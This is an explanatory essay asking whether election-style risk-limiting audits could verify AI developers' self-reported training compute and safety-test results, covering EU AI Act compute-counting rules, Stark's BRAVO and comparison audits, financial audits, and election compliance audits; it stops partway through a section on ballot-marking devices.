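# Could random audits that escalate to full inspection verify an AI developer's compute and safety-test reports?

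## What do AI developers report about compute and safety tests, and who checks it?

Governments that regulate the most capable AI models rely heavily on self-reports, which developers compile from their own records. Developers report training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it gives a rough early indication of how capable the model will be. They also report the results of safety tests, which are structured trials that look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at breaking into computer systems.

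Suppose a developer reports that it used 8×10²⁴ operations to train its new model, a fifth below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the European Union imposes heavier safety duties. The regulator could take the company's word, which is roughly what happens now. Inspectors could instead try a full count, adding up for themselves every computing job that might belong in the total. Or they could compare a random sample of jobs or chips with the developer's records and draw a conclusion about the rest.

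In a risk-limiting audit, election officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots, then count every ballot by hand unless the sample strongly confirms the reported winner. Whether a similar procedure could verify an AI developer's reports depends a good deal on what those reports contain and who can check the evidence behind them.

### The European threshold

The 10²⁵ threshold comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It applies to the total computing used to train a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market)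 must then evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the regulator interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the Commission's interpretation, a provider should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, because companies allocate their chips well in advance. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was calculated.

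A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has no such duty. The Commission asks it only to keep tracking its compute usage and to notify if the total is later set to exceed the threshold. So the developer at 8×10²⁴ sends nothing. It records its figure in the technical documentation that the Act requires most providers to keep, which the Commission's AI Office can see on request. This is an awkward starting point for an audit, because no company has to submit the compute figures most worth doubting, those just under the threshold. An election authority, by contrast, publishes a result for every contest.

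The threshold has not changed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but summaries by two law firms, Paul, Weiss and Mayer Brown (*EU AI Act News*, 2026), list no change to the threshold. The main changes in the Paul, Weiss summary are later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The largest developers passed 10²⁵ some time ago, so a borderline figure today would more likely come from a smaller company or a smaller model, though the difficulty would be the same at any threshold.

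### What goes into the total

"Cumulative" is the hard word in the rule. The Commission's general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then sorts particular cases:

| Compute spent on | In the total? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training (the long first run on a large body of data) and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
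| Training earlier models whose learned values go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work | No |
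| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. Compute spent on discarded samples counts toward the total, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, called the parent. The new model's total excludes the parent's training compute, however large. It also excludes the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training.

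These distinctions make the training compute figure hard to audit. If the same chips run the same kind of calculation on two consecutive days, but the second day's experiment fails and the developer discards the results, only the first day's work counts. An inspector with a perfect meter on every chip would know how many operations took place but not how many counted as training compute. That depends on what the operations were for, and that information is mostly in the developer's records or known to its staff.

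The specialists who advised on how to count training compute also had limited information. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended counting by default all compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters (the numerical values it learns in training), and allowing exclusions only on clear criteria. They acknowledged that much of their guidance came from limited data and informal conversations with company employees. They wrote that only the Chinese developer DeepSeek, among companies that had recently released reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided up its compute.

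### Two ways to work out the figure

The Commission accepts any sound method and describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. Suppose the developer used 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 58.5 days, or about 5.05 million seconds. The Commission takes the peak for this chip as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the total is 4,000 × 5.05×10⁶ × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.40 = 8.0×10²⁴ FLOP.

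The architecture-based method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. The six is the rough number of operations per parameter per token, with two when the model processes the text and four more when the training procedure works backwards to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.33 × 10¹³, again about 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The approximation suits some large dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token. Other designs need their own count of operations.

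Utilisation (U) is the hardest input to verify in the first formula. Invoices and power bills provide evidence of how many chips ran and for how many days, but U is an average over weeks that include stalls, restarts and waiting for data. In a worked example of an image model that needed 200,000 chip-hours, the European Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at about 10²³ FLOP. If the hypothetical developer's chips ran at 52% rather than 40%, the same chips over the same days performed 1.04×10²⁵ operations, which puts the model over the threshold. An inspector who only counted the chips and days would not detect this, even if both counts were correct.

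Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared figure. This check is useful for catching mistakes but weaker against deliberate misreporting, because all the inputs come from one company. A developer that really used 17.3 trillion tokens at 52% utilisation can report 13.3 trillion at 40%, and both formulas will give the same wrong figure.

Both calculations also cover only the main run. Suppose the developer also had the same 100-billion-parameter model generate 12 trillion tokens of training text, which it kept private and mostly discarded. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.2×10¹³, or 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP, and raises the total from an accurate 8.0×10²⁴ for the main run to 1.04×10²⁵. The developer could have left the added compute out of its total if it had made the text public.

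### What the 30% margin allows

Estimates made before a training run ends are bound to be rough, so the Commission accepts a figure if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider should also document its assumptions and their uncertainty.

With a permitted error of 30%, a report of 8×10²⁴ means the true value can be anywhere from 5.6×10²⁴ to 1.04×10²⁵, so it may exceed the 10²⁵ threshold. A company can therefore report honestly, within the permitted error, a figure below the threshold for a model that is above it. This is possible for any report between about 7.7×10²⁴ (which becomes 10²⁵ when multiplied by 1.3) and the threshold. Similarly, a model reported above the threshold may really be below it if the reported figure is no more than about 1.43×10²⁵. The error doesn't matter far from the threshold, because a report of 2×10²⁴,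 for example, allows a true value of at most 2.6×10²⁴.

An auditor would have to decide whether to test the claim that the reported figure is accurate within 30% or the claim that the model used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model's compute is close to that threshold, the first claim can be true while the second is false. The AI Act's duties depend on the threshold claim, because a model falls into the regulated class when its actual compute passes the threshold. But a regulator who wants to show that a provider misreported has to address the accuracy claim, including the words "best judgement", so part of the dispute would be about what the company believed at the time.

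### What developers report about safety tests

Safety-test reports are less standardized than compute reports, which include at least one officially defined number. A developer chooses many of the safety tests, decides how hard to push the model, scores the answers and writes the summary.

The fullest reporting duties in the EU are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers should submit a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company handles severe risks in general, and a Model Report on the individual model. Companies that have not signed the Code report how they intend to comply by other means. Under the Code, signatories also include in the Model Report at least five random samples of inputs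 and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the AI Office asks. This is a small step towards sampling, though the company draws the samples from its own records.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not require companies to hire an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

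The agreement that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX at the end of September 2026 does include outside auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original commitments had no dates. The White House published some in early December, which Stan (2026) set out in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

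The companies have promised to hire auditors, but as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The dated commitments also do not specify which records an auditor may see, whether it repeats any tests or only reads the company's account of them, or what happens if it disagrees with that account. They do not mention training compute. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign on before anyone has settled what it will audit against. The White House may still tighten these commitments, since according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* it has been considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation.

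### Who checks

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review published in April, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify that a figure was accurate, that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs, or that it had not avoided a threshold by, for example, splitting training across several reporting boundaries.

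The finding is strongest for the EU, which has a compute threshold in force. The American reporting rule that Ansari examined came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025. The British government tests models by agreement with developers and sets no compute threshold. Ansari draws a useful lesson from the American order, that a government can administer compute reporting. But the order was never a test of whether reports would be accurate and complete when a company had reason to hide something.

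From 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information from AI providers, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at only 36 people.

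These powers are more useful for checking safety tests than for checking compute. Officials who can run a model can test its dangerous abilities themselves and compare the results with the developer's report, but running a finished model reveals little about how much computing was used to train it. Access to the model's files would give them P, the number of parameters, but they would need the company's records to find D, the number of training tokens. A request for information produces more self-reports, which may be better documented and which carry a penalty if they are false.

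Independent evaluators could do some of the testing, but the European Commission wrote in its 2025 guidelines that the network of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. The Commission's AI Office has since published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

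Erben and colleagues are more hopeful than Ansari that compute can be verified, at least in principle. They say one advantage of compute as a measure is that outsiders can verify it, and suggest that third parties, such as companies that rent out computing power, could confirm usage without seeing a developer's secrets. Ansari agrees that these companies already hold much of the necessary data, because they bill by the chip-hour, but notes that each sees only its own customers and none sees a developer's private data centres.

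The two works are compatible, because one describes what outsiders could verify and the other describes what they do verify. Erben and colleagues also separate two tasks that are easy to confuse: confirming the compute of a declared training run, and establishing that the developer has left no run undeclared. They compare the two formulas and discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. Unlike a risk-limiting audit, these methods, even used together, would not give a regulator a rule, fixed in advance, for how much checking is enough to accept a figure of 8×10²⁴ or for what to do when the evidence falls short.

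## How does a sample-first election audit work?

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, gave election officials a rule of that kind in 2008. His paper *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* defines a risk-limiting audit with risk limit α as a procedure that has at least a 1 − α chance of correcting a wrong reported outcome and never alters a correct one. With a risk limit of 5%, if officials have announced the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the mistake.

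"Outcome" here means who won. The audit does not try to show that the vote totals are exactly right, and nobody expects them to be. The risk limit is the chance of confirming a result if that result is wrong. This differs from the share of confirmed results that are wrong, which will be very small where machines nearly always get the winner right.

In this definition, "wrong" means different from the result of a hand count, which Stark assumes to be the truth in his first paper on the method. People miscount too, but officials repeat a disputed hand count until they are satisfied, and the law generally treats its result as final.

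### The problem Stark was solving

By 2008, many American states checked some ballots by hand. California had required a hand count in a random 1% of precincts since 1965. But Stark (2008) argued in *Conservative statistical post-election audits* that no fixed percentage short of 100% is enough in every contest. Fewer miscounted votes can change the winner when the margin is small, so a 1% sample that is ample for a landslide may be far too small for a close race.

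Statisticians had worked on a better question: if the outcome is wrong, how many precincts must officials check to have a good chance of finding at least one error? But hand counts of paper ballots nearly always find an error, because voters circle names or make faint marks, some of which a person and a scanner read differently. Officials who found a few small discrepancies could not use these older methods to decide whether to confirm the result, check more precincts or recount everything.

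In Stark's method, auditors begin with the hypothesis that the reported winner actually lost, and they examine randomly chosen ballots to see whether they can reject it. If the evidence against it is strong enough, they stop and confirm the winner. If not, they examine more ballots until they have either rejected the hypothesis or counted every ballot. Stark chose this starting hypothesis because putting the wrong candidate in office is worse than spending money to count more ballots than necessary.

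Under these rules a sample can confirm a result but never overturn it, because officials who could change the winner on statistical grounds alone would sometimes take an election away from the person who had won it, according to Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*. Their paper describes the first four risk-limiting audits of real elections, which three California counties ran in 2008. Hall and colleagues found the methods of the time too complex for routine large-scale use. Simpler versions followed, and in November 2017 Colorado ran the first coordinated statewide set of these audits, according to Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues (2018) in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*.

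### A ballot-polling audit, step by step

The simplest version is a ballot-polling audit, in which people read randomly chosen ballots and ignore how the machines read them. The most widely tried method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012.

Suppose Alice and Bob are the only candidates, every ballot has a valid vote, and the machines give Alice 55%. The officials have set a risk limit of 5%. They have a manifest, which lists every batch of stored ballots and how many each batch holds, and they have already checked that the paper is complete and unaltered. The audit then runs as follows:

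1. Start a score at 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from the manifest, find it and read it.
3. If it is a vote for Alice, multiply the score by 1.1. If it is a vote for Bob, multiply by 0.9.
4. If the score has reached 20, stop and confirm that Alice won. If not, go back to step 2.
5. At any point, give up on sampling and count every ballot by hand. The winner of that count is the winner.

If the first four ballots are for Alice, Alice, Bob and Alice, the score goes to 1.1, 1.21, 1.089 and then about 1.2. A handful of ballots barely changes it. After 600 ballots, of which 330 are for Alice and 270 for Bob, the score is just over 20 and the audit can stop. If those 600 ballots had split evenly, the score would be about 0.05.

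Each multiplier is the probability of drawing that ballot if the reported result is correct, divided by the probability of drawing it in a tie. If Alice has 55% of the vote, a randomly drawn ballot is for her with probability 0.55, compared with 0.50 in a tie, so the multiplier for an Alice ballot is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. For a Bob ballot, it is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The score is therefore a running likelihood ratio. When it reaches 20, the ballots drawn so far are 20 times as probable under the reported result as under a tie.

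### Why a wrong result rarely reaches 20

Suppose the race was really a tie, so that Alice did not win. Each draw is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or by 0.9, and the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.

The score's expected value after the next ballot equals its current value. Because the score starts at 1, its expected value stays at 1 however many ballots the auditors draw. The same is true of the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets.

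So the score can't reach 20 very often. Let p be the chance that it ever does, and suppose the auditors stop betting as soon as it does. Stopping leaves the expected score at 1, because the bets they skip are fair. The final score is at least 20 with probability p and otherwise at least zero, so its expected value is at least 20p. Therefore 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 1 in 20, which is the 5% risk limit.

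If Bob actually won, Alice's score is even less likely to reach 20. Suppose her true share is 48%. The average multiplier is then 0.48 × 1.1 + 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.996, so the bets are slightly unfavourable. A tie is therefore the hardest wrong result to catch, and any limit on the chance of reaching 20 in a tie also holds for every other wrong result.

*ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) gives the general version of this argument, using a theorem called Ville's inequality. For any risk limit α, the auditors stop at 1/α, which is 10 for a 10% limit and 100 for a 1% limit.

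The argument covers the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20, so the auditors can check the score after every ballot. In an ordinary significance test, a researcher who checks the data after each observation and stops at the first favourable result will reach false conclusions far more often than the test's stated error rate implies. Here the officials don't need to choose a sample size in advance, and they can extend the sample as often as they like. They can also go to a full hand count early, for any reason. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) point out in *RiLACS* that this cannot increase the risk, since a full count can only correct a mistake.

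The same limit also applies whatever made the reported result wrong, whether a software bug, a badly calibrated scanner or deliberate fraud. The only condition is that the people responsible cannot predict or influence which ballots the auditors will draw.

### Why about 600 ballots are enough

If Alice really has 55%, the score tends to rise, and logarithms show how quickly. Each Alice ballot adds ln 1.1, or 0.0953, to the logarithm of the score, and each Bob ballot subtracts 0.1054. The average gain per ballot is

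0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050.

An increase from 1 to 20 raises the logarithm by ln 20, which is about 3.0. At 0.0050 per ballot, that takes about 600 ballots. Stark simulated 1,000 audits of this kind, which took 598 ballots on average.

The calculation doesn't include the size of the electorate, so a town with 20,000 ballots and a country with 20 million need about the same sample, just as an opinion poll of a large country doesn't need many more respondents than a poll of a small one. In a village with 500 ballots, officials would simply count them all. The risk limit has only a mild effect on the sample size. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the target from 20 to 100, but the logarithm of the target rises only from 3.0 to 4.6, so the average sample grows by about half.

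Sample sizes vary widely from one audit to the next. Published simulations of the method suggest that a quarter of audits need at most 41% of the average sample, and a tenth need more than about twice the average. In Alice's case, one audit in four would stop by about 250 ballots and one in ten would go past 1,250.

The audit can also run long if the winner's reported share is too high. Suppose Alice really won, but with 52% of the vote and not the reported 55%. The multipliers are still 1.1 and 0.9, and because her true share is below about 52.5%, the logarithm of the score falls on average. The audit will probably continue until officials have counted every ballot and confirmed that she won. In Stark's simulations of this case, at least one run in 1,000 needed more than 10 million ballots. His newer method, ALPHA, adjusts the multipliers as the sample comes in and needed about 5,000 ballots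 on average. Misreporting a rightful winner's share can waste the auditors' time, but it doesn't make either method more likely to confirm a loser.

### Checking each ballot against the machine's record

A comparison audit also uses the scanners' records of individual ballots. Many modern scanners save how they read each ballot in a cast vote record, and some can link that record to the particular sheet of paper. Officials publish all the records before drawing the sample, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards, and add them up to check whether they give Alice 55%. Then they draw ballots at random, read each by hand and compare it with its cast vote record.

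Stark compares this to checking an expense report. The employee submits a list of expenses. The accountant checks the addition, then compares a random selection of entries with the paper receipts.

A comparison audit that finds no discrepancies needs far fewer ballots than a polling audit. In Stark's example with a 5% margin and a 5% risk limit, a comparison audit needs about 125 ballot cards and a polling audit about 2,300. At Alice's 10% margin, the comparison audit needs about 62.

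This works because a wrong winner requires many misread ballots. Suppose there are a million ballots and Alice's reported lead is 100,000. One misread ballot can inflate her lead by at most two votes, when the machine gives her a vote that was really for Bob. If she didn't win, the machine must have misread at least 50,000 ballots, or 5% of the total. Each random draw then has at least a 5% chance of finding a misread ballot, so the chance of finding none in 59 draws is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The method behind Stark's figure needs a few more draws so that an occasional discrepancy doesn't force the audit to start again.

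If the margin is halved, half as many misread ballots would be enough to change the winner, so auditors need to draw about twice as many ballots to have the same chance of finding a misread one. The required sample size is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the margin.

In a polling audit, no single ballot shows that anything is wrong. A vote for Bob is just what the auditors expect to see 45% of the time. They have to distinguish a population with 55% Alice votes from one with 50%, and the margin affects this twice. With a margin of m (0.10 in Alice's case), each ballot multiplies the score by 1 + m or 1 − m, so a smaller margin makes every step smaller. Alice's ballots also outnumber Bob's by only a fraction m of the sample, so more of the steps cancel out. Together these make the average gain in the logarithm about m²/2 per ballot. Dividing ln(1/α) by that gives an average sample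 of about

2 ln(1/α) / m²,

a formula that *ClipAudit* (2017) quotes for the BRAVO method. With a 5% risk limit it is roughly 6/m². Halving the margin means four times as many ballots.

The table shows how much the two methods differ at a 5% risk limit. The polling figures are averages from Stark's simulations in which the reported vote shares were exactly right. The comparison figures are his 125-card example scaled to other margins, assuming no discrepancies.

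| Margin | Winner's share | Ballot-polling audit | Comparison audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 60% | 149 | about 31 |
| 10% | 55% | 598 | about 62 |
| 4% | 52% | 3,590 | about 160 |
| 2% | 51% | 14,930 | about 310 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 58,266 | about 620 |

Margins below 1% are uncommon, but *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) says many election officials prefer comparison audits because of the cost of ballot polling at such margins.

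Comparison audits require more capable voting equipment. Stark writes that few places can run them ballot by ballot, because their systems can't save a record for every ballot, can't link the records to the paper, or can't do so without exposing how people voted. Officials can instead compare whole batches by counting every ballot in a randomly chosen precinct and checking the total against the machine's, but this is much more work. Georgia's 2022 audit, which used batches, tabulated more than 231,000 cards. Stark calculated that a method combining batch totals with individually drawn ballots would have needed about 1,300.

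### Orange County, June 2018

Singer and McBurnett (2018), in *Orange County, CA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit*, describe a ballot-polling audit they helped design. The county had 1,447,871 sheets of paper in 7,096 batches. Its voting system could not match machine records to individual sheets, which ruled out a ballot-level comparison audit. The registrar chose three countywide contests with wide margins and set a fairly loose risk limit of 20%, which meant the audit could stop at a score of 5.

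Staff weighed each batch of hand-marked ballots on a precision scale to confirm how many sheets it contained. Officials then rolled ten-sided dice in public to get a 20-digit number, and a published algorithm turned it into a list of sheets to pull, such as sheet 203 of batch 1-3-388. A team of four examined each sheet, with two people reading it and two keeping separate paper tallies.

The closest of the three contests was for county assessor. In the machine count, the winner, Parrish, had about 69% of the vote. The auditors expected to need about 25 valid votes to confirm his majority, but ballots in the county ran to several sheets and only about one sheet in 2.78 carried a vote for assessor, so they needed to pull about 70 sheets. The registrar decided on 160 to be safe. Of the votes for assessor on those sheets, 40 were for Parrish and 23 were for his two opponents. The resulting score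 was between 6 and 7, above the required 5, and the measured risk was 16%. The same 160 sheets confirmed the winners for auditor-controller and clerk-recorder, with measured risks of 1% and 2%. The audit cost less than $4,000.

The auditors also recorded votes in two closer races for which they had set no risk limit. In the race for sheriff, the leading candidate, Barnes, had 49.4% of the reported vote, just short of the majority he needed to win outright. After the sample, the measured risk for the claim that he had missed a majority was 95%. The figure was that high because 160 sheets provide almost no evidence about such a narrow margin, and it doesn't suggest that the claim was false. By the formula for polling audits, confirming the claim at the same 20% limit would have required around 22,000 votes, or roughly 60,000 sheets.

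The pilot's manifest relied partly on the voting system that the audit was supposed to check. Some ballots were on long paper rolls printed by voting machines, and the count of ballots on each roll came from that system. Singer and McBurnett write that this significantly undercut the evidence.

### What the full count does

A risk-limiting audit does not need a sample to be reliable. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which auditors count every ballot by hand with probability 1 − α, correcting the outcome if it was wrong, and do nothing with probability α.

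For a 5% risk limit, officials could roll a twenty-sided die, accept the reported result on a 1, and count every ballot on any other number. They would catch a wrong winner 19 times in 20, and a full count would never overturn a correct result. This procedure satisfies Stark's definition, though officials never calculate a score or need to know the margin.

It also requires counting 950,000 ballots on average in an election with a million, even when the result is right. Alice's ballot-polling audit has the same risk limit, but because it uses sampling, it needs only about 600 ballots if the report is accurate. Bernhard and colleagues describe the art of auditing as keeping to the risk limit while doing less work than a full count when the outcome is correct. If the outcome is wrong, there is usually no saving, because a good audit should end up counting every ballot.

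In a risk-limiting audit, only the full count can correct a wrong result. Officials use the sample to decide when they can safely skip that count. An inspector who applied the same sampling rules to another kind of claim could decide when to stop checking, but couldn't find the right answer without some equivalent of the full count.

### Two guarantees that can come apart

Stark's definition contains two separate guarantees that apply when the claim is false. The chance that the auditors stop and declare the claim confirmed is at most α, and the chance that they replace it with the truth is at least 1 − α.

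Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain why an election audit that limits the chance of confirming a wrong result also guarantees a minimum chance of correcting it. If the claimed result is wrong, the audit confirms it with probability at most α. The rest of the time, the auditors never reach the point where they can stop early, so they inspect every ballot and learn who won. The correction depends on the auditors being able and willing to inspect every ballot, and on everyone accepting what they find.

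The limit on wrong confirmation doesn't depend on carrying out a full count. Suppose Alice's auditors have a budget for only 1,250 ballots and must stop there. If the score reaches 20, they announce that the result is confirmed; otherwise, they announce that it isn't. If Alice actually lost, the chance that they confirm her victory is still at most 5%, because a score that has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 can't have a higher chance of doing so within 1,250 draws. The auditors need only a complete list of ballots to draw from, a random selection, and a reliable way to read each ballot they draw.

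But stopping early has two drawbacks. If Alice lost, the auditors will probably fail to confirm her victory, but they won't have established that Bob won, so they can't put him in office. They could also fail to confirm a true result. A full risk-limiting audit always confirms a true result eventually, if necessary by checking every ballot. With a limit of 1,250 ballots, about one in ten true 55% results would remain unconfirmed through bad luck in the draw, and the auditors couldn't tell these from false claims.

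### From votes to money

An election suits a yes-or-no test because it has a winner. The claim that a model used no more than 10²⁵ operations suits one too. The claim that a reported compute figure is accurate to within 30% is more like a claim about a company's accounts, where an auditor wants to know how large the errors are.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extended the election method to this kind of question. They consider a company with N recorded transactions, each with a reported value. An auditor can investigate any transaction to learn its true value, but doing so is slow and expensive. The auditor wants to estimate what fraction of the total reported money is misstated. If a company reports three sales of €60,000, €30,000 and €10,000, and the €30,000 sale really brought in €24,000, then €6,000 of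 the €100,000 total, or 6%, is misstated.

The auditor first chooses a precision ε and an error probability δ. The procedure then produces a range, no wider than ε, that contains the true fraction of money misstated with probability at least 1 − δ. With both set at 5%, the auditor might report that between 2% and 7% of the money is misstated, using a method whose range misses the true fraction at most one time in 20.

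The mathematics is similar to that of Alice's audit. The auditor in effect keeps a score for each possible value of the misstated fraction, built from bets that would be fair if that value were true. When a value's score reaches 1/δ, the auditor rules that value out. The remaining values form the range, and the auditor keeps drawing transactions until the range is narrow enough. As in an election audit, the auditor can check after every draw without weakening the guarantee.

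Unlike votes, transactions differ in value, so the auditor gives larger ones a higher chance of selection. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, this produced the required range after far fewer checks than selecting all transactions with equal probability. Their procedure can also use an AI system's predictions about which transactions are misstated. Good predictions reduce the number of manual checks, while poor ones save little or nothing. The error probability stays below δ regardless of how good the predictions are.

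The method only estimates the misstated fraction, so someone else has to decide whether a misstatement of 2% to 7% is acceptable. The estimate also doesn't show the direction of the errors, because the method adds up their absolute sizes. A company that overstated some sales and understated others by the same amount would have a correct total but still show a positive misstated fraction.

The method takes two of its assumptions from election audits. First, the auditor needs a list of all the transactions, just as election officials need a ballot manifest. Sampling from the list can't find a sale that the company never recorded. Second, inspecting a transaction must reveal its true value, as reading a paper ballot reveals the vote.

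The method also assumes that no transaction is wrong by more than its recorded value. That is reasonable for overstated income, because a sale recorded at €30,000 can't have brought in less than €0. But an understated transaction can be wrong by any amount. An expense recorded at €100 might really have been €1 million, and it would be one of the least likely to be inspected, because the auditor selects transactions in proportion to their recorded value.

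## What happens when the records behind the count cannot be trusted?

Alice's auditors had a complete set of paper ballots showing how people had voted, but some real elections have left no such record. In 2004, a programming error in the voting machines of Carteret County, North Carolina, destroyed more than 4,000 votes and cast doubt on the outcome of a statewide contest. In 2006, touchscreen machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote for the US House of Representatives from about 15% of voters, far more than would have skipped the race on purpose. The missing votes probably decided the race. A confusing screen layout or a machine fault may have been to blame, but no one could determine the cause, or whom those voters had wanted, from the machines' records.

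*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) contrasts these cases with a June 2006 primary in Pottawattamie County, Iowa. Misconfigured scanners miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and changed the outcome of two. The county ordered a hand recount, which corrected the errors because Iowa still had the paper ballots.

### Evidence-based elections

In 2012, Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner proposed a standard they called evidence-based elections. Under it, officials should find the right winner and give the public convincing evidence that they have, "or else admit that they cannot", as *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) puts it. Meeting the standard takes a suitable voting system, then a check on the records, then a risk-limiting audit.

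The voting system should be software-independent, a term that Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced in 2006. In a software-independent system, an unnoticed software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Paperless machines fail this test. A system is *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. US federal voting guidelines adopted the weaker property in February 2021.

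Ballots can be mishandled even in a well-designed system, so officials carry out a compliance audit, which checks that the paper records include every valid vote exactly once and that nobody has altered them since. Jamroga and colleagues give an example. Before opening a box of ballots, officials compare its seal with a photograph taken at the polling place. If the seal looks disturbed, they interview everyone who had custody of the box, examine every ballot for signs of forgery, and compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in.

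An election fails its compliance audit if officials can't find strong evidence that staff followed the procedures, even if nobody finds evidence of a breach. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that officials should then declare no winner and run the election again.

The risk-limiting audit begins only after the records pass the compliance audit. Appel and Stark warn in *Evidence-Based Elections* that an audit of untrustworthy paper can replace a correct outcome with a wrong one. Suppose Alice won and the machines reported it correctly, but someone later swapped thousands of her ballots for forged votes for Bob. The sample would fail to confirm her victory, officials would count all the paper, and the count would put Bob in office. The guarantee from the previous section, that a risk-limiting audit never alters a correct result, holds only if the paper is trustworthy.

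### The dispute over ballot-marking devices

A paper record can be wrong from the start. A ballot-marking device lets a voter choose candidates on a touchscreen and then prints a paper ballot, which the voter usually carries to a scanner. Malicious software could show a vote for Alice on the screen and print one for Bob. Even a perfect count of every ballot could then confirm the wrong winner. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* that an audit after the election can't detect the switch, because the paper trail itself is wrong.

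There are good reasons to use the devices anyway. Some voters can't see, read or mark a paper ballot. Federal law requires private and independent voting, and some advocacy groups support the devices as a way to provide it, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2022). The devices also stop people from voting for too many candidates or leaving ambiguous marks.

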